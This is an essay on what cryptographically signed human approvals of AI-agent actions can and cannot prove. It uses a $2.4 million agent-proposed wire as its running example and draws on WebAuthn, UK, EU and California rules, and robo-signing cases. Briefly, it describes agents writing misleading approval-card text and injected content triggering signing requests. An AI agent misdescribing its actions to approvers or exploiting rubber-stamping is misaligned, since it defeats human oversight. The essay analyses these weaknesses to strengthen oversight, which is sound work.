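# Cryptographic attestation of human approvals and the rubber-stamp problem

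## What a signed approval is and what rubber-stamping means

A signed approval is a digital signature, made with a key assigned to an approver, over a statement that an action may proceed. The approver is the person whose approval the action needs before it can proceed. The actions are usually hard to reverse, such as releasing a payment or deleting data. The operator is the organization that runs the approval system and whose decisions need approval. The verifier is whoever checks the record afterwards, such as an auditor, a regulator or a rival firm. A signature lets the verifier check which key approved what without relying on the operator. The rubber-stamp problem is that the signature doesn't show whether the approver looked at the request. Someone who studied it for an hour produces the same kind of signature as someone who tapped a fingerprint reader while on the phone.

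The running example, a $2.4 million wire transfer, comes from *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An AI agent called agent-recon-7 proposes the transfer. Company policy requires two people to approve wires above $100,000. One of the two approvers is Jordan Chen, a controller (the officer responsible for a company's accounts), who appears in the records as jchen-controller. In the sample data, Chen has fifteen minutes to answer, and the signature arrives three minutes and 35 seconds after the system issues the request. Schrock's draft is an individual submission with no standing as a standard, and two revisions of it appeared in August 2026. It is still useful, partly because Schrock lists at length what a valid record fails to establish.

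Schrock observes that companies that already ask for human approval typically get a click in a workflow tool, recorded in a database that the operator can edit. The signature is meant to replace the click and this record.

### Keys, hashes and devices

Software generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. A program uses the private key to compute a third number, the signature, from a document. Anyone with the document, the signature and the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the private key was used to make that signature for exactly that document. Working out the private key from the public key would take more computation than anybody has, so a successful check is very good evidence that the private key was used.

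Documents vary in length, so programs first reduce them to a hash, a short string of fixed size that acts as a fingerprint. Schrock's draft uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. Changing the amount of Chen's wire by one cent produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same hash. The signature covers the hash, so in effect it covers every character of the request.

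A passkey is a signing key for one website or service, which a person uses by touching a device or by giving it a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. With each signature, the device returns two yes-or-no flags that show whether someone touched it (user presence) and whether it checked a PIN or a biometric (user verification). Some passkeys never leave the device that made them, while others are copied across a person's devices. Schrock recommends keeping the key on one device and having the verifier reject any signature whose user-verification flag is "no".

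Private keys that never leave a device are usually stored in dedicated hardware, either a small security key that plugs into a computer or a chip inside the computer or phone. The hardware signs on request but never releases the private key, so an intruder who takes over the computer can't copy the key but can still request signatures. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a widely deployed agent framework that kept its keys where software could read them, so a single malicious email was enough to leak them. Hardware storage prevents that kind of leak. But the paper also explains that once a signing session is open, requests reach the hardware in the same form whether they reflect the operator's wishes or were planted by an attacker in something the agent read.

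Device attestation addresses a different worry, that the supposed hardware key is really a file on a laptop. It is a manufacturer-backed statement about the hardware or software that holds a key. Typically, the manufacturer builds its own signing key into its devices, and a device uses that key to sign a statement that a newly created key originated in that model of hardware. Schrock recommends collecting the statement when the approver first registers. The statement covers only the device, so a security key stolen along with its PIN would still produce a valid one.

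A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can run code and prove which code it ran. The processor keeps the environment's memory out of reach of the rest of the machine, computes a hash of the code loaded there, and signs that hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier who knows the hash of the published approval software can then confirm that the operator ran that software and not an altered copy, which helps when the operator is under suspicion. This proof only covers the machine, however, and Schrock distinguishes existing standards for attesting platforms from evidence that a named human authorized an action.

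### From the signature to the decision

Suppose a verifier has the record of the wire, and the signature checks out. It is tempting to conclude that Jordan Chen decided the payment should go ahead. That conclusion packs together seven claims:

1. This key signed: the private key registered for jchen-controller produced the signature.
2. This person used it: Chen operated the key, and nobody else did.
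3. The approval covers this action: $2.4 million to this account, and no other transfer.
4. The screen showed this content, and not some friendlier description of it.
5. Chen read it.
6. Chen understood it.
7. Chen deliberated, which is to say weighed the reasons for and against before approving.

Cryptography firmly establishes that Chen's key produced the signature and that the signature covers this action. The evidence that Chen used the key is weaker. It includes the device's flags and the company's directory of who holds which key, but a directory entry is somebody's assertion. Schrock writes that a receipt by itself does not prove that jchen-controller is a particular natural person. It is harder still to establish what the screen showed. Software can include a hash of the intended display text in the signed data, but a compromised screen can still show something else. Schrock calls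 this the gravest risk in the protocol. The full remedy would be a trusted display, a screen that neither the requester nor the operator controls and that shows the exact content being signed. Schrock concedes that without one, the approver depends on audits and procedural controls.

No signature scheme can show whether Chen read, understood or deliberated over the request, because it has no access to what went on in Chen's head. Schrock says explicitly that verification does not establish comprehension. Evidence has to come from how people behave over many requests or from what they can say about a request when asked.

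A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. Chen may have settled the matter in a meeting the day before and barely glance at the screen, having deliberated at length but read almost nothing. Or Chen may deliberate carefully over a screen that shows the wrong transfer. Proof of attention is worth very little if the display was false, so the early claims have to be established first.

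Some recent proposals address the middle of this chain. McConvey (2026) reports in *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* that the firm iProov has an experimental protocol that binds a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais (2026) wants biometric checks to link "deliberate approval" to specific actions. But a person can press the approve button deliberately without having deliberated about the action. A face scan at the right moment is decent evidence that a person was there to press the button, but not that they thought about what they were approving.

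### Schneier's argument and the replies of 2000

Cryptographers have long known about the gap. In "Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures" (*CRYPTO-GRAM, November 15, 2000*), the security expert Bruce Schneier attacked the new laws that gave digital signatures legal force. He argued that a signature, in law, is evidence of intention. A judge who sees a paper that Alice signed knows that she held it and has some reason to believe that she read it and agreed, but can't tell from her digital signature whether she agreed to the document or even saw it.

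The reason is that Alice's computer performs the calculation. Schneier had signed thousands of electronic documents without ever doing the arithmetic himself: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." With the email program PGP, he chose a menu item, typed a passphrase and clicked OK. He then had to trust that the program signed the message he meant and did not send a copy of his key to someone else. A rogue version could display one message and sign another. Moving the key into a secure module would not help, he added, because the module still depends on the untrusted computer for input and output (the 2026 work on hardware keystores faces the same problem with agents). So a valid signature proves that the private key was present in some computer at the time. Schneier thought it a small step to infer that Alice entered the key herself, and a much larger one to infer that she intended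 to sign this document. His remedy was a small trusted computer with its own screen and keyboard, on which Alice would read and sign. Even then, he noted, the security would depend on that device rather than on the mathematics.

Replies appeared within two days on the cryptography mailing lists. Peter Wayner (2000) thought the standard far too severe, since pen and ink would fail it as well. He noted that children forge their parents' signatures, people swap pages inside contracts, and the law asks only for a mark made with the intent to bind oneself, so an X will do. A correspondent posting as "obfuscation" (2000) argued that if we can never trust what a computer does on our behalf, the argument applies to all of computing, not just signatures. Mac Norton, quoted by Choate (2000), granted that someone could swap the document before Alice signed but doubted that it was practical or easy.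 Galt (2000) pointed out that the banks he knew of had stopped checking handwritten signatures on checks, so almost anything would be an improvement.

Lynn Wheeler's (2000) reply seems the most useful because it treats forgery, intention and understanding separately. Wheeler says that digital signatures are much harder to counterfeit than written ones, but that the act of signing is less closely connected to the signer's intention. On paper, the text and the signature are on the same object, so the signer can't be looking at one sheet while the pen signs another. Wheeler considers the question of whether the signer understands the text to be about the same problem in both media.

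*Crypto-Gram* printed more cases from its readers that December. Louis Mamakos brought up the check-signing machine, which puts a real person's signature on 5,000 paychecks that the person never sees. People accept this for payroll but probably wouldn't for contracts. Douglas Davidson compared digital signatures to seals, which show that a certain object was present but give little evidence of who held it; in the literature of cultures that use seals, relatives and close associates often misuse them. Ben Wright agreed that digital signatures do not prove intent, but defended the new federal law on the ground that it only prohibits denying a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic.

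The critics were right about the name and the law. A signature can be legally valid without proving what the signer thought, and paper signatures never proved that either. None of the critics defended the inference from a valid signature to an intention, and several explicitly gave it up. Norton's doubt about practicality has held up worst. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes approval cards on which the agent itself writes the text that the person reads. The person approves that description and the system executes the call behind it, so a mismatch between the two doesn't require hacking a screen.

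Schneier's argument also has a limit that matters more now than it did when he made it. His remedy would give Alice a screen that accurately shows what she is signing, but it wouldn't help if she didn't look at it. The payroll machine is a better example of that problem, since it works exactly as designed and no one has deceived the person whose name it signs.

### Proving who held the key and proving what the person intended

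In security engineering, non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny having authorized or done something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, divides it into two kinds. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and engineers can achieve it reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect that followed. The review treats this as an open problem that "cannot be solved by more cryptography".

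Other work from the same year attributes signatures only to the key holder. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, cites the US government's Digital Signature Standard for non-repudiation, and the standard supports attribution to the holder of the signing key. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, on their own approval scheme. Under three stated hypotheses, they proved that each approval binds to one action and works only once, and that the scheme provides what they call "key-level" non-repudiation.

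Surapani and colleagues say the intent gap arises because a person approves a goal, an AI agent reasons its way to a concrete action, and the reasoning leaves no cryptographic record connecting the two. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording what a human delegated to an agent, illustrates the gap. It stores the authorization but leaves other software to check whether the agent's actions match it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) at least distinguishes an action within limits that a human signed earlier from one that a human specifically approved, using a separate flag for each.

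The review offers two ways to close the gap between goal and action. One is formal proof that the action falls within the original instruction. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes something similar, attaching to the action a compact proof that it satisfies a written specification. Such a proof can be excellent evidence about the action, but it involves no human judgment about whether the specification was wise. The other way is to have a person approve each consequential action, as Chen does with the wire. This closes the gap, because Chen signs the exact transfer. But the signature doesn't show that the rest of the definition is met, including that Chen understood the transfer, and sending everything to Chen may make that understanding less likely.

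### Rubber-stamping, quick judgment and honest error

Rubber-stamping is approving a request without examining it closely enough to notice a reason to refuse. Chen's approval of the wire was a rubber stamp if Chen, handling the request the same way, would have missed a mismatch between the beneficiary account and the supplier's invoice when both were on the screen. This is true even if the actual wire was correct.

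The time an approval takes does not show whether it was a rubber stamp. A controller who has released the same weekly payment for six years may need only four seconds, because only two fields ever change and the controller checks both. This is fast expert judgment, and it would catch a mismatch in either field. It may well fall short of deliberation, since four seconds is too short to weigh reasons, so an approval can be neither a rubber stamp nor a considered decision. A request can also stay open for forty minutes while the approver is at lunch and then be approved without review.

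The outcome also does not show whether an approval was a rubber stamp. An approver who compares the invoice with the account and is fooled by a good forgery has made an honest error, because they examined the request and would have caught an ordinary problem. An approver who signs a sound request without examining it has rubber-stamped it but done no visible harm. Where most requests are sound, most rubber stamps will be of this kind, so counting bad payments does not measure rubber-stamping. Seeing the reason to refuse and signing anyway, from collusion or under a threat, is a separate problem, and Schrock admits that requiring several distinct approvers does not stop it.

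Under this definition, someone can be a careful approver for one kind of fraud and a rubber stamp for another. Chen, for example, might check every amount but never check an account number. Because the definition depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, a single record can hardly ever show that an approval was a rubber stamp. Showing this requires many decisions by the same person, or requests with a known fault, and the rates at which people catch such faults have to be measured by experiment.

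### Why AI agents make this pressing

People rubber-stamped requests long before AI agents existed, but agents change how many requests there are and who writes them. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* notes that agents increasingly sign code changes, certify documents and vouch for software releases on their operators' behalf. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published for one common protocol between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. Because this figure counts tools rather than approval requests, it indicates that requests are increasing but not how many there are.

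If every request took three minutes and 35 seconds, as the sample wire did, an approver who did nothing else could handle about 134 in an eight-hour day. A hypothetical agent that files a request every minute, day and night, would produce 1,440 a day. Reviewing them at that pace would take 86 hours, or the full working day of eleven controllers. A company with only one controller would probably end up with approvals that took around twenty seconds each. Some requests may need no more time than that, but the controller has to read them to find out which.

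Schrock thinks every human check turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many requests, a claim he bases on experience and doesn't support with data. His draft therefore requires operators to reserve signed approvals for high-risk, infrequent actions, and recommends automatic rules for the rest, such as spending thresholds and lists of permitted recipients. This is probably the right approach, but most decisions then depend on the rules, so someone has to have thought them through. For example, under a policy that requires approval for wires over $100,000, Chen would never see a transfer of $90,000.

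## Stating what the record has to prove

A dollar threshold decides which wires reach Jordan Chen. Someone also has to write down what Chen must do with each wire before signing. "A human approved this" is true whether a controller phoned the supplier to confirm the account number or pressed a button to clear a notification. A verifier who doesn't know which of these the company promised has nothing to check the record against.

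Lawmakers have already drafted standards of this kind, mostly for decisions about people, such as whether to hire an applicant or stop a benefit. Probably none of them covers a payment to a supplier, but they are useful models because they specify what a reviewer has to do, know or be able to change. International pledges to keep humans in control of AI are much vaguer.

### California's three conditions

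The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The duties apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision about someone "without human involvement". Under the regulations' definition, human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the technology's output, to "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

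Each condition needs its own kind of evidence. A training record can serve for months as evidence that a person knows how to interpret the output. A written company policy can establish the person's authority. Analysis has to happen again for every decision, so Chen's careful work on Monday's wire is no evidence about Tuesday's. A company can therefore have excellent records of training and authority but none of analysis, which is what is missing when someone rubber-stamps a decision.

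The regulations don't require a business to involve a human, but a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions doesn't have to give notice before using the technology, offer people an opt-out or explain the result to them. This gives businesses a reason to claim human involvement on weak evidence, and a verifier should read their records with that in mind.

The regulations also allow for people who take part in a decision without meeting the conditions. When a consumer asks how a business reached its decision, the explanation may include what such a person did. A company can therefore record that someone clicked without calling it a review. Under an exception for appeals, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. This reviewer must consider whatever the consumer sends in. That duty is probably easier to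 check than the analysis of an output, since the consumer knows what they sent and can see whether the reply addresses it.

### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

Since February 5, 2026, British data law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. Parliament put the same test into the rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). When a significant decision about someone is solely automated, the organization owes that person safeguards, which Huq (2026) describes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* as rights to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

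The data protection regulator, the ICO, set out its reading of "meaningful" in draft guidance of March 31, 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
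- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria every time. Spot checks don't suffice, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement in a decision either. The ICO also tells organizations to record how the human was involved, which a log of names and times wouldn't show.

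These criteria are still a regulator's draft. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* says the older guidance will remain available until the new text is final after consultation, and the new text will feed into a statutory code of practice. On November 13, 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO has already applied the test to hiring. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence to the contrary. In its case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The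 ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager enters them by hand.

A verifier who had asked only for this manager's training record would have found it in order. The case study also shows why certifying a reviewer once and for all makes little sense, because the manager was meaningfully involved in some decisions that afternoon and not in others.

Misclassifying decisions can be expensive. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a penalty under the EU's version of the rule. The Dutch regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Part of the fine was for telling drivers too little about this. Uber has appealed. The regulator treated the decisions as fully automated,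 so the case offers little guidance on how much a reviewer has to do, but it suggests how much a credible record of human review might be worth to a company.

Huq argues that a British official who relies on an AI recommendation has a duty to inquire into the system itself, so a public authority may have to do more than put a capable person in charge. The argument rests on the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which the education secretary ordered a council to carry out an earlier plan to replace its grammar schools. The secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock held that the secretary had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, and so lacked the information needed to decide.

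Under the *Tameside* standard, judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough where AI contributes heavily to a decision. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an official leans on a recommendation, the more a rational decision depends on knowing whether the system is reliable. Huq's argument is a proposal for how courts should apply the duty, but it points to information that most approval records would leave out. Chen's record would need to show not only the wire and the invoice but also what Chen knew about agent-recon-7, such as how often the agent had proposed a wrong account before.

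### The EU's overseers and the second pair of eyes

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but most of the requirement concerns the system's design. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, consolidated to July 27, 2026, a provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it "are enabled" to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

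A reviewer can understand automation bias and still give in to it when tired. A record that the system meets these design requirements is good evidence that a careful review was possible, but the verifier needs separate evidence that one took place.

The Act sets stricter rules for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do a great deal of harm, the requirement does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

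Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system's logs must identify the people who verified the match. The Act's explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. Two names in a log are therefore evidence that two people confirmed the match, but weak evidence that they did so separately. If the second person saw the first one's confirmation before looking at the faces, the match may have had only one real review. The same applies to the two approvers on the $2.4 million wire. To judge whether they worked separately, a verifier would want to know what the second approver's screen showed and when.

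None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in stages from August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27, postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Article 113*). Until the relevant date, a company that claims to follow Article 14 can be held to that claim only if its contracts or policies include the commitment.

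### Making a signature state its meaning

The US Food and Drug Administration dealt with a narrower problem in 1997, when it issued 21 CFR Part 11, its rules for electronic records and signatures in the industries it regulates. The Federal Register notice (1997) and the eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, current to June 2026, both require a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". These details must also appear on any display or printout that people read.

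A paper form often makes a signature's meaning obvious, because the signer writes on a line marked "Reviewed by". A digital signature has no such label, and it is computed the same way whether the signer wrote, witnessed, approved or merely received the document. If Chen's wire proved fraudulent, Chen could claim that the signature only acknowledged the request, while the company insisted that it recorded a full review. Including the meaning in the signed data settles in advance what the signature meant and who has to answer for the review.

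Unlike a bare signature, a stated meaning can also be false. If Chen signs the words "I compared the beneficiary account with the invoice" without having compared them, Chen has made a false statement, which an employer or a court can penalize. More specific wording is harder to explain away later than "Approved", which is compatible with almost any amount of attention.

The statement is still not evidence that the comparison took place. Software usually supplies the wording, and if the only button that releases the payment is labeled "Reviewed and approved", anyone who wants to release it has to claim a review. A person who expects someone to check may hesitate before signing a specific falsehood, but this deterrent effect probably fades if nobody checks for years.

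### Robo-signing

Around 2010, US mortgage companies came close to testing this on a large scale. In many states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a house. It can win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn written statement, from someone with personal knowledge of what the borrower owes. Demand for these affidavits had risen steeply. Analysts expected banks to repossess 1.2 million homes in 2010, up from 100,000 in 2005, according to the International Business Times' *GMAC showed bad faith in Maine foreclosure*.

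Jeffrey Stephan headed the document processing team at GMAC Mortgage, part of the company later called Ally Financial. The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* describes his job as reading foreclosure papers for accuracy and legal justification. The International Business Times reported that he testified to signing about 400 documents a day and, six months earlier, to signing 10,000 a month. At 400 a day, someone who did nothing else for eight hours would have 72 seconds for each document. Other lenders worked on a similar scale. In the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell*, a Chase employee said the company's managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month. She gave only the group's total, so we can't tell how fast any one manager signed.

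Each affidavit looked fine on its own. It had a name, a signature and a sworn statement of personal knowledge, which says more specifically what the signature meant than Part 11 would require. The volumes were suspicious, but 72 seconds might be enough to check one balance against one screen. Lawyers exposed the practice by putting Stephan under oath and asking what he had done.

A lawyer in a Florida foreclosure case was the first to question Jeffrey Stephan, in the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009). Thomas Cox, a lawyer for a Maine homeowner named Bradbury, questioned him much further in June 2010. According to a press account quoted by the blog emptywheel, Cox then told the court how each assertion in Stephan's affidavit compared with his testimony. Stephan had sworn that he had personal knowledge of the facts, that he had custody of the loan documents, and that the attached copy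 of the note was accurate. His testimony showed that he had neither the knowledge nor the documents, and that he had no idea whether the copy was accurate because he didn't look at the attachments. He also hadn't signed the affidavit in front of a notary.

The mortgage companies called these defects technical and maintained that the loan details were correct, as they may have been for many of the loans. But the court was accepting the affidavit in place of a trial. If nobody had read the file, the judge had no reason to think the details of this particular loan were correct.

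Ally halted evictions in 23 states. In Vermont, GMAC replaced an affidavit and conceded that the original "may not have been executed on personal knowledge", as the judge recorded in the Vermont Superior Court's *GMAC Mortgage, LLC v. McCarty* (2010). The Maine trial court threw out the Bradbury foreclosure but left the lender free to file again. It also ordered Fannie Mae, which owned the mortgage, to pay what Bradbury had spent on proving bad faith, according to Justia's summary of *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*. The trial court declined to hold GMAC in contempt, and Maine's highest court upheld that decision. The dissent in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* objected that the trial judge should at least have held a hearing, because the misconduct might have affected many similar cases. In 2012, Ally, Chase and three other large servicers settled with the federal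 government and 49 states for about $25 billion over robo-signing and other abuses.

The sworn wording did very little to make anyone read the files, at least while nobody was asking questions, but it mattered a great deal afterwards. Federal courts can order whoever submits an affidavit in bad faith to pay the other side's expenses, and can hold them in contempt. A borrower invoked that rule over another of Stephan's affidavits in *US Bank National Association as Trustee for BAFC2006-1 v. James*, in the US District Court for the District of Maine. If Stephan had signed a form that read "approved for filing", Cox would have had far less to challenge, because the form would have contained nothing false.

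### Turning the rules into claims

An operator can use Cox's method before anything goes wrong by writing the standard of review as separate claims, each of which could be false. The legal texts supply four elements: authority, information, analysis and freedom to refuse. Authority and freedom to refuse are easy to confuse. Company policy may give Chen the power to stop a wire while Chen's manager makes it clear that stopping one would hurt Chen's career, so the record needs evidence on both.

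The table applies the elements to Chen's wire and splits information into what Chen could see about the payment and what Chen knew about the agent.

| Element | Claim about the wire | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | When Chen signed, Chen had the power to approve or stop this payment. | A dated policy naming Chen's role; a test in which Chen's refusal blocks a payment | The payment left before Chen signed, or could have left without the signature |
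| Information about the request | Chen had the amount, the beneficiary account and the supplier's invoice available before signing. | A reliable record of what the screen displayed | The invoice was missing, or the screen showed a different account |
| Information about the system | Chen knew how agent-recon-7 tends to go wrong. | Training records; error reports that Chen received before signing | Nobody had measured the agent's errors, or nobody had told Chen about them |
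| Analysis | Chen compared the account with the invoice and would have noticed a mismatch. | Chen refuses similar requests that contain a mismatch; Chen gives reasons specific to this wire | Chen approves requests with obvious mismatches; Chen admits under questioning to not having looked |
| Freedom to refuse | Chen could have refused without being overruled as a matter of course or punished. | Earlier refusals that stood, with no effect on the refuser's pay or position | Managers routinely reversed refusals, or set a quota that left no time for them |

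## Proving that an authorized person approved

All of these claims are about Jordan Chen, so they fail if somebody else made the signature. To connect the signature to Chen, a verifier needs the data that Chen's device signed and the directory entry that assigns the device's key to Chen. Engineers have specified the signed data in great detail, but the directory entry is an ordinary office record and is probably the weaker evidence in most companies.

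The signed data follow *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed its third version on August 25, 2026. The standard is mainly for logging in to websites. In an approval system, the operator's server takes the place of the website, and Chen uses a fingerprint to release a payment instead of to log in.

### Enrolling the key

Before approving anything, Chen must enroll a key. The operator's server sends Chen's browser an identifier for Chen's account and a challenge, a random number that should be at least 16 bytes long. Chen touches the device and usually also enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint. The device generates a new key pair for this service alone and keeps the private key. The browser sends back the public key and the challenge. The server checks that the response came from the right web address and that the challenge is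 the one it just issued, which prevents anyone from replaying an old response. It then stores the public key under Chen's account.

None of these checks establishes that the person at the keyboard is Chen. W3C leaves that to the service, and in its walk-through a user may reach the enrollment page by signing in with an existing username and password. The passkey is then no better evidence of identity than the password was at enrollment. W3C also describes a more careful method, in which an employer mails an employee a preconfigured security key and sends a temporary PIN by another route, so that someone who steals the parcel doesn't have the PIN.

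Device attestation also takes place at enrollment, and the information it provides depends on the manufacturer. Devices of the same model often share an attestation key, in which case the statement identifies the model but not Chen's particular device. With "self attestation", the device signs the statement with the new key. Any program could do the same, so the verifier learns nothing about the hardware. Some devices return no statement. Devices made for companies can include a serial number in the statement, which is probably the most useful option for approvals. If the company recorded the serial number of the device it gave Chen, a verifier can check that the two match.

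W3C doesn't require a service to keep the attestation after enrollment. An operator that expects outside scrutiny should keep it anyway, together with the browser's data from the same session, because nobody can check the manufacturer's signature again without both.

### What the device signs

When the wire needs approval, the ceremony (W3C's word for a protocol that includes what the person does) runs as follows:

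1. The server sends the browser a new challenge, which an approval system can tie to the wire.
2. The browser writes a short text called the client data, which contains the challenge, the page's web address and the type of operation.
3. The browser hashes this text with SHA-256 and sends the device the 32-byte result, along with the service's domain name.
4. The device, or the browser if the device has no screen, shows a prompt. Chen touches the device and, if the service requires it, passes a PIN or biometric check.
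5. The device puts together the authenticator data, which consists of a 32-byte hash of the domain name, one byte of flags and a four-byte counter.
6. The device signs the authenticator data and the hash of the client data together.

If ‖ means joining two strings of bytes, the result is:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

Without optional extensions, the device signs 37 + 32 = 69 bytes. These bytes don't include Chen's name or the time of day, and the wire amount can appear only inside a hash, which the device signs without examining the data it was computed from.

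The flags are the only part of the 69 bytes that describes what a person did, or where the key can be. Four of them matter here:

| Flag | What "yes" means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User presence | Someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. | Who it was, and whether they had seen the request |
| User verification | The device accepted a PIN, password or biometric before signing. | Which of these it accepted, and from whom |
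| Backup eligibility | The key's settings, fixed at creation, allow copies on other devices. | Whether any copies exist |
| Backup state | The key currently has a backup. | Where the copies are, and who can use them |

According to W3C, user verification does not give the service "a concrete identification of the user". Two signatures with the user verification flag indicate that the same user made both, but W3C counts everyone who shares a device as one user. If Chen shares a device with an assistant, either of them could have made each signature.

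One of W3C's published test cases shows how little a valid signature can prove. Its flags byte is 00011001 in binary, which means that someone was present, the device did not verify them, and the key can be copied and is currently backed up. The signature counter is zero. If this were the approval of the wire transfer, a verifier would learn only that someone touched a device that had a copy of Chen's key.

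A careless operator could easily accept approvals made without a PIN or biometric check. Under the default user verification setting, "preferred", the device tries to make that check, but the server ignores the flag that shows whether it succeeded. An approval system has to change the setting to "required" and reject signatures without the flag. It should do this from enrollment onward, because W3C warns services not to count the flag as a second factor the first time a key sets it.

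The standard's use of the word "consent" can also mislead. W3C describes a signature as the device's assertion that the user has consented to a specific transaction, and defines consent as agreement that "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". But the device can detect only the touch, PIN or fingerprint, so a verifier can't cite the standard as evidence that Chen read anything.

The signature counter helps detect copied keys. It goes up with every signature, so if the server receives a value no higher than the last one, two copies of the key may be in use. W3C calls this a signal, not proof, because a faulty device or two responses arriving out of order would look the same. Devices without a counter always return zero. Auditors can't use gaps in the counter to find approvals that the operator has deleted, because the counter may rise by any positive amount and some devices use a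 single counter for every service.

When the response arrives, the server looks up the public key registered to Chen's account. It checks the operation type, challenge and web address in the client data, then the domain hash and flags in the authenticator data, then the signature and finally the counter. A verifier can repeat most of these checks years later if the operator has kept the client data, authenticator data, signature and public key. But if the challenge is random, an outsider has to take the operator's word that the server issued it for this request.

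### Who decides that the key is Chen's

Suppose an administrator opens an enrollment session for jchen-controller and registers their own security key. The checks on the challenge, address and attestation all pass, because the device and the ceremony are genuine. From then on the administrator can sign as Chen. Chen may never find out, because W3C encourages services to let people register several keys, and Chen's own key would still work. If the administrator had replaced Chen's key instead, Chen's next attempt to sign would fail, which might prompt someone to investigate.

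This weakens one of the main promises of the proposal that the wire example comes from. Schrock wants the operator to route approval requests but be unable to forge approvals, since it never has the approvers' private keys. The operator can't sign with Chen's key, but if it also runs the directory, it can enroll another key and call it Chen's. Schrock treats the directory as a separate root of trust and leaves the strength of its identity checks to whoever runs it. Verifiers are supposed to choose independently which directory to rely on, but in many companies the only one available will be the operator's.

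A company can make false entries harder to create by having someone outside the approval team check Chen's identity in person, and by telling Chen through a separate channel about every new key. The entry should record who made it, when, what they checked and which device they enrolled. A verifier can also easily test the entries without cryptography by showing Chen the list of keys under Chen's name and asking whether they are all familiar.

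The company may also have revoked Chen's key a week before the wire went out. Schrock notes that checking a receipt offline does not show whether a key is still valid. The device does not sign a clock time, so a verifier needs other evidence of when Chen signed and what the directory contained at that moment.

### Hardware keys, software keys and keys the operator holds

The value of the flags depends on where the private key is stored. If the private key never leaves a security key or dedicated chip, anyone who wants to sign as Chen needs access to that device and, if the operator requires user verification, must also pass its check. The main drawback is that losing the device means losing the key, so Chen should enroll a spare, and each spare is another device to track.

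With a software key, anyone who can read the program's storage may be able to copy the key and produce identical signatures. The flags are also weaker evidence, since a program can set user verification to "yes" without checking anything. According to W3C, a service can judge whether the flag is authentic by inspecting the attestation. Without a trustworthy attestation, the service can't tell what software set the flags or whether it verified the user.

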